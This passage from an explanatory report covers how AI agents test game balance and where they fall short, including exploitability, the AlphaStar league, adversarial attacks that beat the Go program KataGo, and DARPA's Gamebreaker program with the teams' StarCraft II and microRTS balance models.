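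Developers can also train new agents for every version of the rules, including some trained only to beat a particular option. This is the most direct protection against missing a dominant strategy, but it is slow. The quickest hockey attacker in *NHL 26* took 16 minutes to train. At that speed, training a new agent for each of three robots in all 260 rounds of the *Workshop Warfare* search would take 208 hours on one machine, not counting the test games. Training new agents for only the ten best versions would take eight hours.

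Better players can also make each game take more computing time. The whole five-number experiment on *Generals* took about 65 minutes on one PC because its simulated games are fast. *RuleSmith* needed about 40 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors for roughly 3,500 games between its larger models. At that rate, the 4,900 games needed to distinguish a 52 percent win rate from 50 percent would take 56 hours for a single matchup.

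## How do agents find weaknesses in a strong opponent?

Balance tests are only as reliable as the agents used in them, and even a very strong agent can have weaknesses that never show up in ordinary games. To look for these weaknesses, researchers keep the agent's policy fixed and train a second agent solely to beat it.

### Best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write u(π′, π) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy π′ against policy π. A best response to π is the policy π′ that makes this payoff as large as possible. The exploitability of π is the amount by which that payoff exceeds v, the value of the game, which is what the same player would earn if both sides played perfectly:

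exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v, with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Both players have the same options, so v = 0. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same throw earns, per round:

- Rock: ½·0 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·1 = 0
- Paper: ½·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·(−1) = 0.25
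- Scissors: ½·(−1) + ¼·1 + ¼·0 = −0.25

Always throwing paper is the best response, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. A player who picks each throw a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Always playing paper is itself a terrible strategy, with an exploitability of 1, because always playing scissors beats it every time. A best response can therefore be much weaker overall than the player it beats.

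But perfect play can leave a weakness undiscovered. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each throw equally often only breaks even against one who favors rock. To profit from an opponent's mistakes, an agent has to depart from this equilibrium strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to do this. Its training opponents include strong agents, past versions of itself and a set of deliberately weak policies written by hand.

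Computers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games, and Go, with about 10^172 possible positions, is too large. In larger games, researchers train an attacking agent and use its results as a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might exist.

### Training against a growing pool

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent favoring rock will lose to a newer version favoring paper, which will lose to one favoring scissors, and the next version may return to rock. One remedy is to keep the old strategies and train against a mixture of them.

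Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general method called policy-space response oracles:

1. Give each player a pool of policies, which can start with a single policy that moves at random.
2. Play each policy in one pool against each policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to assign a probability to every policy, for example its share at equilibrium, as in the fighting game with three characters.
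4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other pool with these probabilities. The result is an approximate best response to the mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pools, play the missing matchups and return to step 3.

If both pools start with only rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, and the next new policy is scissors. Once the pools contain all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply gains anything against that mixture, so the search can stop.

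This example needs every strategy in the game, which would be infeasible in a large game. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that, in many games, the share of strategies needed for an equilibrium shrinks as the game gets longer. They also warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium may be unprepared for situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability of being the opponent.

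The method takes a lot of computation because each new policy needs its own training run and adds matchups to the table. With 30 policies per player, the table has 900 matchups. Researchers are still developing variants, such as the one in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), where language models write the policies as computer code, which makes them easier for people to interpret.

### The AlphaStar league

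AlphaStar, a program that plays the real-time strategy game *StarCraft II*, used a related method on a much larger scale. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve learning agents, all of which began by imitating human players from 971,000 recorded games. The league regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as opponents, and after 44 days it contained almost 900 players.

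The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were supposed to beat everyone. They played 35 percent of their games by self-play and 50 percent against past members of the league. The remaining 15 percent were mostly against old opponents they could no longer beat and agents that had exposed their flaws. When a main agent drew an opponent from the past members, it chose each one with a probability proportional to

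(1 − x)^p,

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. With p = 2, an opponent it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. A rare but effective counter-strategy therefore gets plenty of attention, whereas in an equal mixture of 900 players the agent could almost ignore it.

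Three other agents, called main exploiters, were trained only to beat the current main agents. If an exploiter rarely won, it also practiced against earlier versions of those agents. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reached a time limit, the league saved a copy of it. The league then reset the exploiter to its original, human-like policy, and it had to look for a weakness again. The last six agents, called league exploiters, looked for strategies that beat every member of the league.

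DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a *StarCraft* player practice by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everybody. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the standard Elo formula, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84 percent of games.

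The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and develop a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

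*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a new attacker was trained against each finished policy until the attacker stopped improving. A policy trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all policies trained with leagues, policy-space response oracles and similar methods.

### How an agent beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions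 the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents to attack the Go program KataGo. An attacker could submit any position to a copy of KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. During games, it could only make legal moves.

The attacker started with a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker would have lost every game to the full program at first, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they matched it against a later version or one that searched more.

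The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass. KataGo's network predicted an easy win, but under the computer scoring rules it was using, a few of the attacker's stones inside KataGo's territory kept that territory from counting. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

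They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different attack. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then encircles the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network evaluates these ring-shaped groups badly. It typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

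| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72 | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. If the players take each color equally often, the game's value is 0, so the 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo means its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

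The attack took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. People can also use it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a human professional almost unbeatable.

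The attacker plays badly. A novice on the team beat it, and the Go server ranked it at about novice level after more than 2,300 public games. Its strategy suits one opponent but is poor against others.

### Why the defenses failed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

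Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. For the second defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They hoped this would help KataGo recognize a large ring.

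| Defense | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
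| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The nine rounds partly protected KataGo. With at least 16 visits, the final version usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. The newly trained attacker, which needed less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of games at the lower search setting but almost none when KataGo searched more. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

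The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of their work, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has little data about them. They also take an enormous number of forms, depending on the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the empty points around it. The network doesn't generalize well from one form to another, even though people can see that the same defense works in all of them.

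In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. According to the developer, similar shapes occur in ordinary games where this rule makes no difference, and the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring problem.

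Later work reports some improvements, but none of it establishes that a Go program can withstand a new attacker trained specifically against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines transformer and convolutional layers in a program that Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust against ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results against trained attackers. Instead of training an attacker, the method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) searches for settings where an agent fails, which takes less computation.

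### Is the fault in the player or the game?

The ring attack exposes a fault in KataGo rather than in the rules of Go. A defender has a simple legal response, capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. An overpowered character, by contrast, keeps its advantage even against opponents who know exactly what to expect.

One way to tell whether a strategy exploits a flaw in the player or in the game is to retrain the losing agent against it, then let the attacker adapt and see who wins. If the retrained agent finds a reliable counter, the flaw was in the player. If its only good response is to adopt the same strategy, the game probably has an overpowered option. In the fighting game from the previous section, an agent that keeps losing to the strengthened character A would learn to pick A too.

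An agent's failure to learn a defense through retraining does not prove that no defense exists. KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack after nine rounds of retraining, and someone who knew nothing else about Go might wrongly conclude that the rules favor whoever builds the trap.

It therefore helps to try the strategy against varied opponents. Without retraining, the ring attacker won only 6.1 percent of games against another Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. These results, together with its losses to novices, make a fault in Go itself very unlikely.

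However, testing against several opponents can still mislead if they were all trained by similar methods, because they can share a weakness. Human players adapted the ring attack and used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two other strong programs, so a test against only those five could make the strategy look unbeatable. A wargame test could mislead in the same way if every computer-controlled adversary was trained by the same method.

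Tseng and colleagues propose a standard of robustness that suggests a more direct test. A program is at fault for a loss if, at any moment in the game, a person of ordinary skill could have taken over and consistently done much better without knowing how the game went. In the ring games, an amateur who takes over in time can win virtually every time by capturing the stones inside the ring. This test may not yet be possible for a new game with no experienced players, and a strategy that beats every available opponent could still have an undiscovered counter.

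## What did DARPA's Gamebreaker program try, and on which games?

DARPA's Gamebreaker research program paid nine teams to measure the balance of existing games and then look for small changes that would destroy it. Game studios measure balance to repair it, but DARPA wanted to cause imbalance because a change that gives one side an unexpected advantage in a simulated war might point to a weapon or tactic worth having in a real one.

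The program started in May 2020. Its manager, Air Force officer Dan Javorsek, hoped to find a general method for measuring and manipulating balance in commercial games, according to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020). He wanted to later apply the method to the simulated wargames that the US Defense Department uses for training.

### What DARPA asked for

The terms come from DARPA's *Gamebreaker*, a call for proposals that the agency issued in February 2020. DARPA defined balance by wins, as described earlier: players of equal skill should each win about half their games. Each team had to:

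1. Automate the measurement of balance in an existing game.
2. Identify the numbers, units and rules that affect balance most.
3. Derive a "game balance state equation," a formula that predicts the balance from those factors.
4. Use the formula to recommend the smallest change that would unbalance the game.

Suppose a team found that one side, Blue, wins a share of games equal to roughly

w = 0.5 + 0.02a + 0.005h,

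where a is the percentage added to the attack strength of Blue's units and h is the percentage added to their health. If a win rate of 60 percent counts as imbalance, Blue needs 5 percent more attack or 20 percent more health. Attack is therefore the cheaper way to break the game, provided that a percent of attack and a percent of health count as equally large changes.

A realistic equation would need many more terms, and some effects would depend on others. DARPA pointed to finance, aircraft design and epidemiology, where researchers have derived such relationships from observed results despite having too many combinations to try them all. Teams could report each factor's influence as a coefficient, like the 0.02 and 0.005 above, or in a tornado plot, a bar chart with the most influential factor at the top.

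Mukai and colleagues note that earlier methods for balancing games mainly look for one set of good values, not for the boundary where balance fails. Their program finds points on that boundary by playing games near it, without using an equation. An equation can also be used to make predictions about settings nobody has simulated, though those predictions may be wrong.

DARPA wanted each team to report, as percentages, how much a capability such as a weapon adds to Blue's win rate and how much a strategy or tactic adds. A team can measure the effect of a strategy or tactic only if its agents can use it.

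Even a very complicated game is easy to judge if both sides have identical forces, because neither can have an advantage. DARPA expected teams to start with nearly identical forces and gradually make them more different. It treated agents mainly as a way to produce replays, the complete records of games that the analysis needed. But it warned that the agents' quality would matter, since more creative agents explore more of the possible strategies.

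#### Changes chosen by the government

In the second half of the program, the government would supply its own changes to the games, such as a new weapon or rule, and the teams would predict how each one affected the balance. DARPA said it wanted to avoid "trivial or absurd solutions" and to see evidence that a method was flexible rather than tailored to a few convenient cases.

This is a hard test for an equation because a formula fitted to the health and attack of existing units has no term for a weapon that did not exist when the team collected its data. Unless the team can describe the new weapon in those terms, it has to play more games and refit the formula.

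#### Time and money

The program had two nine-month phases. In Phase 1, each team measured balance in its first game. In Phase 2, it tested changes to that game and applied its method to a second one. DARPA capped the award at $500,000 per phase, or $1 million per team.

Defense Daily (2020) reports that all nine teams received $1 million contracts, with demonstrations planned for January 2021 and for August and September 2021. DARPA could decline Phase 2 after seeing the first results. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020) calls $1 million almost minuscule by Pentagon budget standards.

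### The testbeds

DARPA's long-term interest was in "Mosaic" warfare, its concept of assembling forces from many different sensors and weapons as a campaign requires. The simulations it wanted for studying this did not exist yet, so it used commercial and research games as substitutes. It asked for games that met as many of these criteria as possible:

- The game is an open-world real-time strategy game.
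- The result depends on the accumulated effects of many "effects chains," which are sequences such as spotting a target, deciding to attack it and hitting it.
- Users can give units different attributes, such as speed, range, cost, damage and reliability.
- Units can act alone or in teams, and more than two sides can play.
- The game has counterparts to air, sea, ground, space or cyber operations, each with its own limits and pace.
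- One unit can do the sensing, another the deciding and a third the acting.
- The game runs faster than real time.

The nine teams chose 13 testbeds between them.

| Testbed | What it represents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II* | A science fiction war among three species, with resource gathering and construction | Aurora Flight Sciences with MIT; BAE with UC Santa Barbara and AIMdyn; EpiSci; Heron Systems; Purdue University |
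| *Spring: 1944* | Battles of the Second World War | Blue Wave AI Labs; Lockheed Martin with Cycorp |
| *microRTS* | A miniature war with workers, bases and a few types of soldier | Purdue University |
| *miniRTS* | A simplified war, for AI research | EpiSci |
| *DeepRTS* | A simplified war, for AI research | Heron Systems |
| *OpenRA* | The wars of the *Command & Conquer* series, in rebuilt versions of the games | Blue Wave AI Labs |
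| *Zero-K* | Battles between armies of robots | Radiance Technologies with BreakAway Games |
| *FreeCiv* | The growth of rival civilizations, played in turns | Radiance Technologies with BreakAway Games |
| *Command: Modern Operations* | Military operations across a whole region, from the Cold War to the present | Northrop Grumman with Hazardous Software and Matrix Games |
| AFRL Strategem Wargame | Armed conflict, in a wargame from the Air Force Research Laboratory | BAE with UC Santa Barbara and AIMdyn |
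| Google Research Football | Soccer, with simulated physical contact between players | Aurora Flight Sciences with MIT |
| TORCS | Car racing | Northrop Grumman with Hazardous Software and Matrix Games |
| Multi-agent Particle Environment | Simple objects moving on a flat surface | Lockheed Martin with Cycorp |

When DARPA announced these games, it did not say how fast each one runs or how much teams could edit it. Accounts of the teams' work describe the editing for some of them. In *StarCraft II*, the BAE team changed the health and attack strength of individual unit types. In *microRTS*, the Purdue team changed the starting conditions and could also move units or reduce their health during a game.

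*Command: Modern Operations* offers the most detailed military data. Its developers built its units from public information about real weapons, and Breaking Defense reports that Northrop Grumman could replace those figures with more accurate ones, such as undisclosed missile speeds or sensor ranges. The game also limits what players know, for example by showing an enemy submarine only where a sensor last detected it. Joshua Bernstein of Northrop Grumman said that editing the units would let his team examine the assumptions a weapon's designers had made.

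DARPA's own list of games in the program includes the professional edition of *Command* and another wargame, the Air Force laboratory's Strategem. But a company representative quoted in ASDNews' *NOC Awarded DARPA Gamebreaker Contract* (2020) calls *Command* the only wargame in the program.

Speed matters because the methods require many games. A balance test of 4,900 games would take 68 days on one computer if each game ran in real time and lasted 20 minutes, but about 16 hours at 100 times that speed.

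Five of the nine teams chose *StarCraft II*, making it the most popular game. Researchers had already trained strong agents for it, so teams had existing work to build on. Its value as a model of military command is less certain. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) treats it as a testbed for command and control, but acknowledges that people still debate whether machine learning can help with real command and control problems.

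#### Why each team needed two games

DARPA required a second game to check that a method could work outside the game a team had developed it for. A method that worked in two games might also work in a military wargame.

Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save* (2020) describes this requirement as an AI that breaks one game and then tries to break the other without modification, but the call for proposals only requires teams to apply the same methodology to both. A team could therefore train new agents and fit a new equation for the second game, as long as it followed the same procedure. This weaker requirement is more realistic, because what a program learns about the health of alien soldiers doesn't apply to a car race.

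The choice of games also affects how much a success would show. DARPA asked for two games of different types and suggested a fantasy game and a sports game, though elsewhere in the same document it assumed the second would be another real-time strategy game. Northrop Grumman paired naval warfare with car racing, and Aurora paired *StarCraft II* with soccer, so both met the request for different types. MIT Technology Review's *Having mastered Space Invaders, chess, and Go, AI tackles video soccer* quotes the soccer simulator's developers, who say it requires a balance of short-term control, learned concepts such as passing, and high-level strategy.

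EpiSci, Heron Systems and Purdue each paired *StarCraft II* with a simpler real-time strategy game. Success in both games would show that a method can handle a more complicated version of the same kind of problem, but would be weaker evidence that it suits other kinds of simulation.

### A model of a *StarCraft II* battle

*Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, by Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, is the most detailed public account of a team's work. The researchers worked at BAE, AIMdyn and UC Santa Barbara, and Javorsek, the program manager, was a coauthor. The team studied a minigame in which soldiers called Marines fight creatures called Roaches, with no resources to gather and nothing to build.

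The researchers varied four numbers: Marine health, Marine attack, Roach health and Roach attack. Health is how much damage a unit can take before it dies, and attack is how much damage it deals. They picked 601 combinations at random, with each number within 50 percent of its default value, and recorded ten games for each, for a total of 6,010.

#### The Koopman operator

The next step was to learn a model that predicts how a battle will develop. Battles are hard to model because their rules are nonlinear, so effects do not simply add up. For example, a Marine's attack matters only if the Marine is alive and close to a Roach.

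A nonlinear system can sometimes become linear if one measures more things about it. Suppose a system has two numbers, x and y. At every step, x halves and y grows by x². The square makes the rule for y nonlinear. But if an observer also keeps track of s = x², the rules become

x → x/2,  y → y + s,  s → s/4.

Each new value is now a sum of the old values, each multiplied by a fixed number. Rules like this are easy to fit to data and quick to calculate.

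The Koopman operator, named after the mathematician who described it in 1931, carries every possible measurement of a system forward by one step. It is always linear, even when the system is not, but it may need infinitely many measurements, so researchers choose a finite set and accept an approximation.

Avila and colleagues divided the battlefield into 100 boxes. For each box, they counted the Marines and weighted the count by their health, then did the same for the Roaches. They added two scores that the minigame calculates, for a total of 202 measurements. If z(k) is the list of measurements at step k, and θ₁ to θ₄ are the four unit numbers, the model is

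z(k+1) = A · [z(k), θ₁z(k), θ₂z(k), θ₃z(k), θ₄z(k)].

The products let the effect of a number depend on the situation, so Marine attack can matter more when a certain box contains many healthy Marines. The right-hand side has 5 × 202 = 1,010 inputs, so the table of weights A contains about 204,000 numbers. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the total squared error when predicting each step of the recorded games from the previous step.

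#### Which number mattered most

Before balancing the game, the researchers measured how strongly each of the four numbers affected the final scores. They fitted a separate statistical model to the results and calculated how much its predictions changed when one number changed slightly. Marine attack had by far the largest effect, and the other three had little. This agrees with a well-known *StarCraft II* strategy of upgrading Marines' attack early in the game.

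The ranking also depends on the two scores used to measure it:

Score = 10 × Roaches killed − Marines killed

Killed value = 100 × Roaches killed

The first score counts a dead Roach ten times as heavily as a dead Marine, and the second leaves out dead Marines. A stronger Roach attack could therefore kill many more Marines without changing either score much. This may explain why Roach attack seemed unimportant, but not why Marine attack mattered more than Roach health, since both directly affect how many Roaches die.

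The Koopman model produced nearly the same ranking as the recorded games. The researchers treat this as validation, but they trained the model on the same games, so the match does not show that the model can predict new games.

#### Balancing the battle

To measure balance, Avila and colleagues compared how much of its original health each side still had:

J = Σ [M(k)/M(0) − R(k)/R(0)]², summed over steps k = 15 to 20.

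Here M(k) is the total health of the Marines at step k, and R(k) is that of the Roaches. If the Marines have 80 percent of their health left and the Roaches 30 percent at all six steps, J is 6 × 0.5² = 1.5. If the figures are 60 and 50 percent, J is 0.06. The researchers used the model to search for settings with J near zero.

The researchers found many such settings, which seemed to lie on a curved surface in the space of the four numbers. This surface is similar to the state equation that DARPA wanted, because it describes how a change in one number can offset a change in another. The smallest change that unbalances the game would be the shortest step that leads far enough away from the surface. They did not calculate this step. Their published example instead goes from an unbalanced game to a more balanced one.

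They then checked the model against the real minigame by playing ten new games at each of several settings near the surface and calculating J from the results. For most settings, the model's J and the game's J rose and fell together. Some of the recommended settings lay outside the range of the training data, where there is less reason to trust the model.

In one example, the researchers kept both sides' health the same but lowered Marine attack from 7 to 4.39 and Roach attack from 21 to 17.23.

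| Average over ten games | Original | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Marines (%) | 100 | 20 |
| Length (steps) | 14.5 | 65 |
| Marine health left at the end (%) | 55 | 2 |
| Roach health left at the end (%) | 3 | 16 |

The rebalanced fights were much closer, but the Roaches won eight of the ten. By DARPA's definition, the game may have gone from favoring the Marines to favoring the Roaches. Ten fights are too few to be sure, because evenly matched sides would split them at least this unevenly about 11 percent of the time.

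Avila and colleagues argue that win rates are a poor measure here because *StarCraft II* is deterministic, so the same starting position always produces the same winner. Two of their ten starting positions slightly favored the Marines and eight slightly favored the Roaches. Determinism is a good reason not to replay one position many times, but researchers could still draw hundreds of positions at random and count how often each side wins. That count would matter a great deal to a military planner, because one side can win nearly every fight even when every fight is close.

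Choosing steps 15 to 20 may also have contributed to the uneven result. Those steps come around the end of an original fight but less than a third of the way through a rebalanced one. The search did not reward balance between the two sides after step 20.

#### What the fixed agents leave untested

The researchers used the same pretrained agents, which DeepMind had developed for this minigame, in every game across the 601 settings so that only the unit numbers and starting positions would differ. They assumed that the agents were about equally skilled at every setting.

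That assumption is doubtful, since trained agents keep using their old strategies when the rules change. With weaker Marines, for example, it might be better to retreat and shoot from a distance, but an agent trained with stronger ones may still charge. The study therefore measures which side wins if neither side adapts, and some of the imbalance it finds could come from the agents' old strategies.

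Avila and colleagues could leave the players' decisions out of their formula because fixed agents always respond to the same situation in the same way. The weights in A therefore describe the rules and the agents together. Retraining the agents would make the weights incorrect, and the researchers would have to record new games.

For *Towards Balanced Wargames*, Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), from Michigan State University and Northrop Grumman, built a simple game in which one side attacks a coast and the other defends it with missiles. Seven numbers describe an attack plan and 15 describe a defense plan. The researchers use an evolutionary search rather than fixed strategies. The search improves a population of attack plans and a population of defense plans in turn, testing every plan against every opposing one. They judge the game's balance from the resulting plans.

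This answers the objection but takes far more computation. With 50 plans on each side, one round of the search needs 2,500 battles. One round at each of 601 settings would take about 1.5 million battles, compared with the 6,010 games in the *StarCraft II* study. Because of this, Raj and colleagues designed their game to run quickly.

### Purdue's *microRTS* system

The Purdue team trained a neural network to predict who would win a game in progress, then looked at what the prediction depended on. *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. In *microRTS*, workers gather resources, bases produce workers and barracks produce soldiers. Light soldiers are fast but do little damage, while heavy ones are slow and do a lot.

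The system works in a loop:

1. Existing *microRTS* programs play games against copies of themselves.
2. At every step of each game, the software records 15 maps, which show things like the terrain and the location and health of units. It also records 15 separate numbers, including each side's total health, number of units and average position.
3. A neural network learns to predict each player's probability of winning, the total length of the game and the time remaining.
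4. A second method ranks the inputs by how much they influenced the prediction.
5. The team uses the ranking to decide what to change, and plays again.

The software also estimates the network's uncertainty by making the same prediction many times, each time switching off different parts of the network at random. If the predictions vary widely, the network was probably trained on too little data about that kind of situation, and the team can arrange more games with similar situations.

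#### Shapley values

The ranking uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the people who produced them. Here the game's features replace the people, and the gain is a change in the predicted chance of winning.

Suppose the network gives Player 0 a 50 percent chance of winning when it has no information about the game. That chance rises to 70 percent if the network is told only that Player 0 has more health, to 60 percent if it is told only that Player 0 has more units, and to 90 percent if it is told both.

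Health adds 20 points if the network is given it first (from 50 to 70) and 30 if it is given it second (from 60 to 90). Its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The number of units adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full rise of 40 points. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order, or approximates that average when there are too many orders to check.

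In one example, the most important features for predicting a win by Player 0 were that player's horizontal position on the map and the opponent's unit count and health. The team then proposed two mid-game changes: moving Player 0's units toward the enemy base and removing some of the opponent's health.

#### Does a good predictor cause the win?

Remaining health predicts victory in *microRTS* because it reflects which side is already ahead, like the halftime score in a soccer match. An army has more health left because of its earlier decisions, its weapons or its starting position, and the ranking does not show which of these made the difference.

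Removing the opponent's health would probably help Player 0 win, so health is a cause in a narrow sense. But nobody in the game can remove it directly. A commander would need something like a longer-range weapon, which might cost so much that the army would be smaller. A useful test would add the weapon at its full price and play the game from the beginning.

The effect of position is less clear. Player 0's units may be near the enemy base because Player 0 is already winning and has pushed the enemy back. In that case, moving the units forward earlier might leave Player 0's own base undefended and lose the game. To find out, a researcher could save a game, make two copies, move the units forward in one, and play each copy to the end many times. If Player 0 wins more often from the changed copy, moving the units forward helps in that situation.

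DeLaurentis and colleagues made a start on this by changing the current situation in a game and watching what followed, but they presented a video demonstration instead of win rates from many games. They did not change the rules, so their work does not directly answer DARPA's question about the smallest rule change that would unbalance the game.

Some features are also hard to rank because they nearly always change together. When a unit dies, for example, its side loses both a unit and that unit's health. The network can predict equally well by relying mainly on either feature, so retraining it might change their order even though the game is the same.

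The *StarCraft II* study has an advantage here because its researchers set Marine attack at random before each battle, so the outcome could not have influenced it. If battles with stronger Marine attack end differently on average, the attack strength caused the difference, at least with those agents.

When several numbers change at once, it can still be hard to tell which one mattered. In an example from *RuleSmith*, Empire won every game under the initial rules. The search program then tripled the damage done by Nomads, cut the health of Empire's soldiers from 13 to 9, and changed starting resources and production costs. The results became almost even, but it is unclear how much each change contributed. The researchers could find out by undoing the changes one at a time and in different combinations.

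#### Later Purdue papers

The team published two papers on *microRTS* in 2021. In *Mission Engineering and Design using Real-Time Strategy Games*, Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues (2021) had identical programs play from unequal starting conditions. This makes causes easier to find, because a designer can choose the starting conditions and both sides play the same way. They then made three changes to a balanced game and examined how the important features shifted. They report that the network successfully predicted the probability of winning.

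In *Toward Automated Game Balance*, DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues (2021) report that their system can identify the cause of an imbalance and adjust the game to correct it. They illustrate this with one unbalanced game. Since they measured balance by the network's predicted chance of winning, an error in the network could make an unbalanced game look repaired. Counting wins over a few thousand plays of the adjusted game would be a more direct check.

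In a related master's thesis, *Feasibility of Game Theory and Mechanism Design Techniques to Understand Game Balance*, Balasubramani tried to avoid neural networks, using game theory to detect imbalances in *microRTS* and look for their causes. He objects that restricted play, which bans one option at a time, reveals little about how a game's mechanisms depend on each other. He also suggests that designers could use his approach to create imbalance on purpose, which was DARPA's aim.

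### What is known about the results

DARPA lists Gamebreaker as complete but gives no results on its program page, and no overall evaluation appears to be public. The agency should have detailed records, since it required a final report from each team for every phase the team completed. At the end of Phase 2, teams also had to demonstrate their methods and hand over their software, with enough documentation for outside experts to continue the work.

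The published studies show that two teams built working models of balance in small games. One team also used its model to make a lopsided battle much closer. Neither study shows that its team found the smallest change that would unbalance a game, and no public figures show how well any team predicted the effects of the government's perturbations.

Evidence from a second game is also missing. The BAE team's paper covers *StarCraft II* but not Strategem, and the Purdue papers cover *microRTS* but not *StarCraft II*. DeLaurentis and colleagues say they designed their system to work in more complicated games, and their 2020 presentation lists such games among their future plans.

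Most claims about military uses date from the start of the program. In August 2020, Bernstein told Breaking Defense that Gamebreaker's methods would apply directly to how the armed services plan joint operations. Northrop Grumman was then still building its system and planned to test it first against other computer players in *Command*.

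## What do language-model agents add?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, to make decisions, often with tools such as a code shell. It can read a game's rules, manual or code, guess where a loophole might be and test the guess in a few tries. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, needed 380 million games to discover box surfing.

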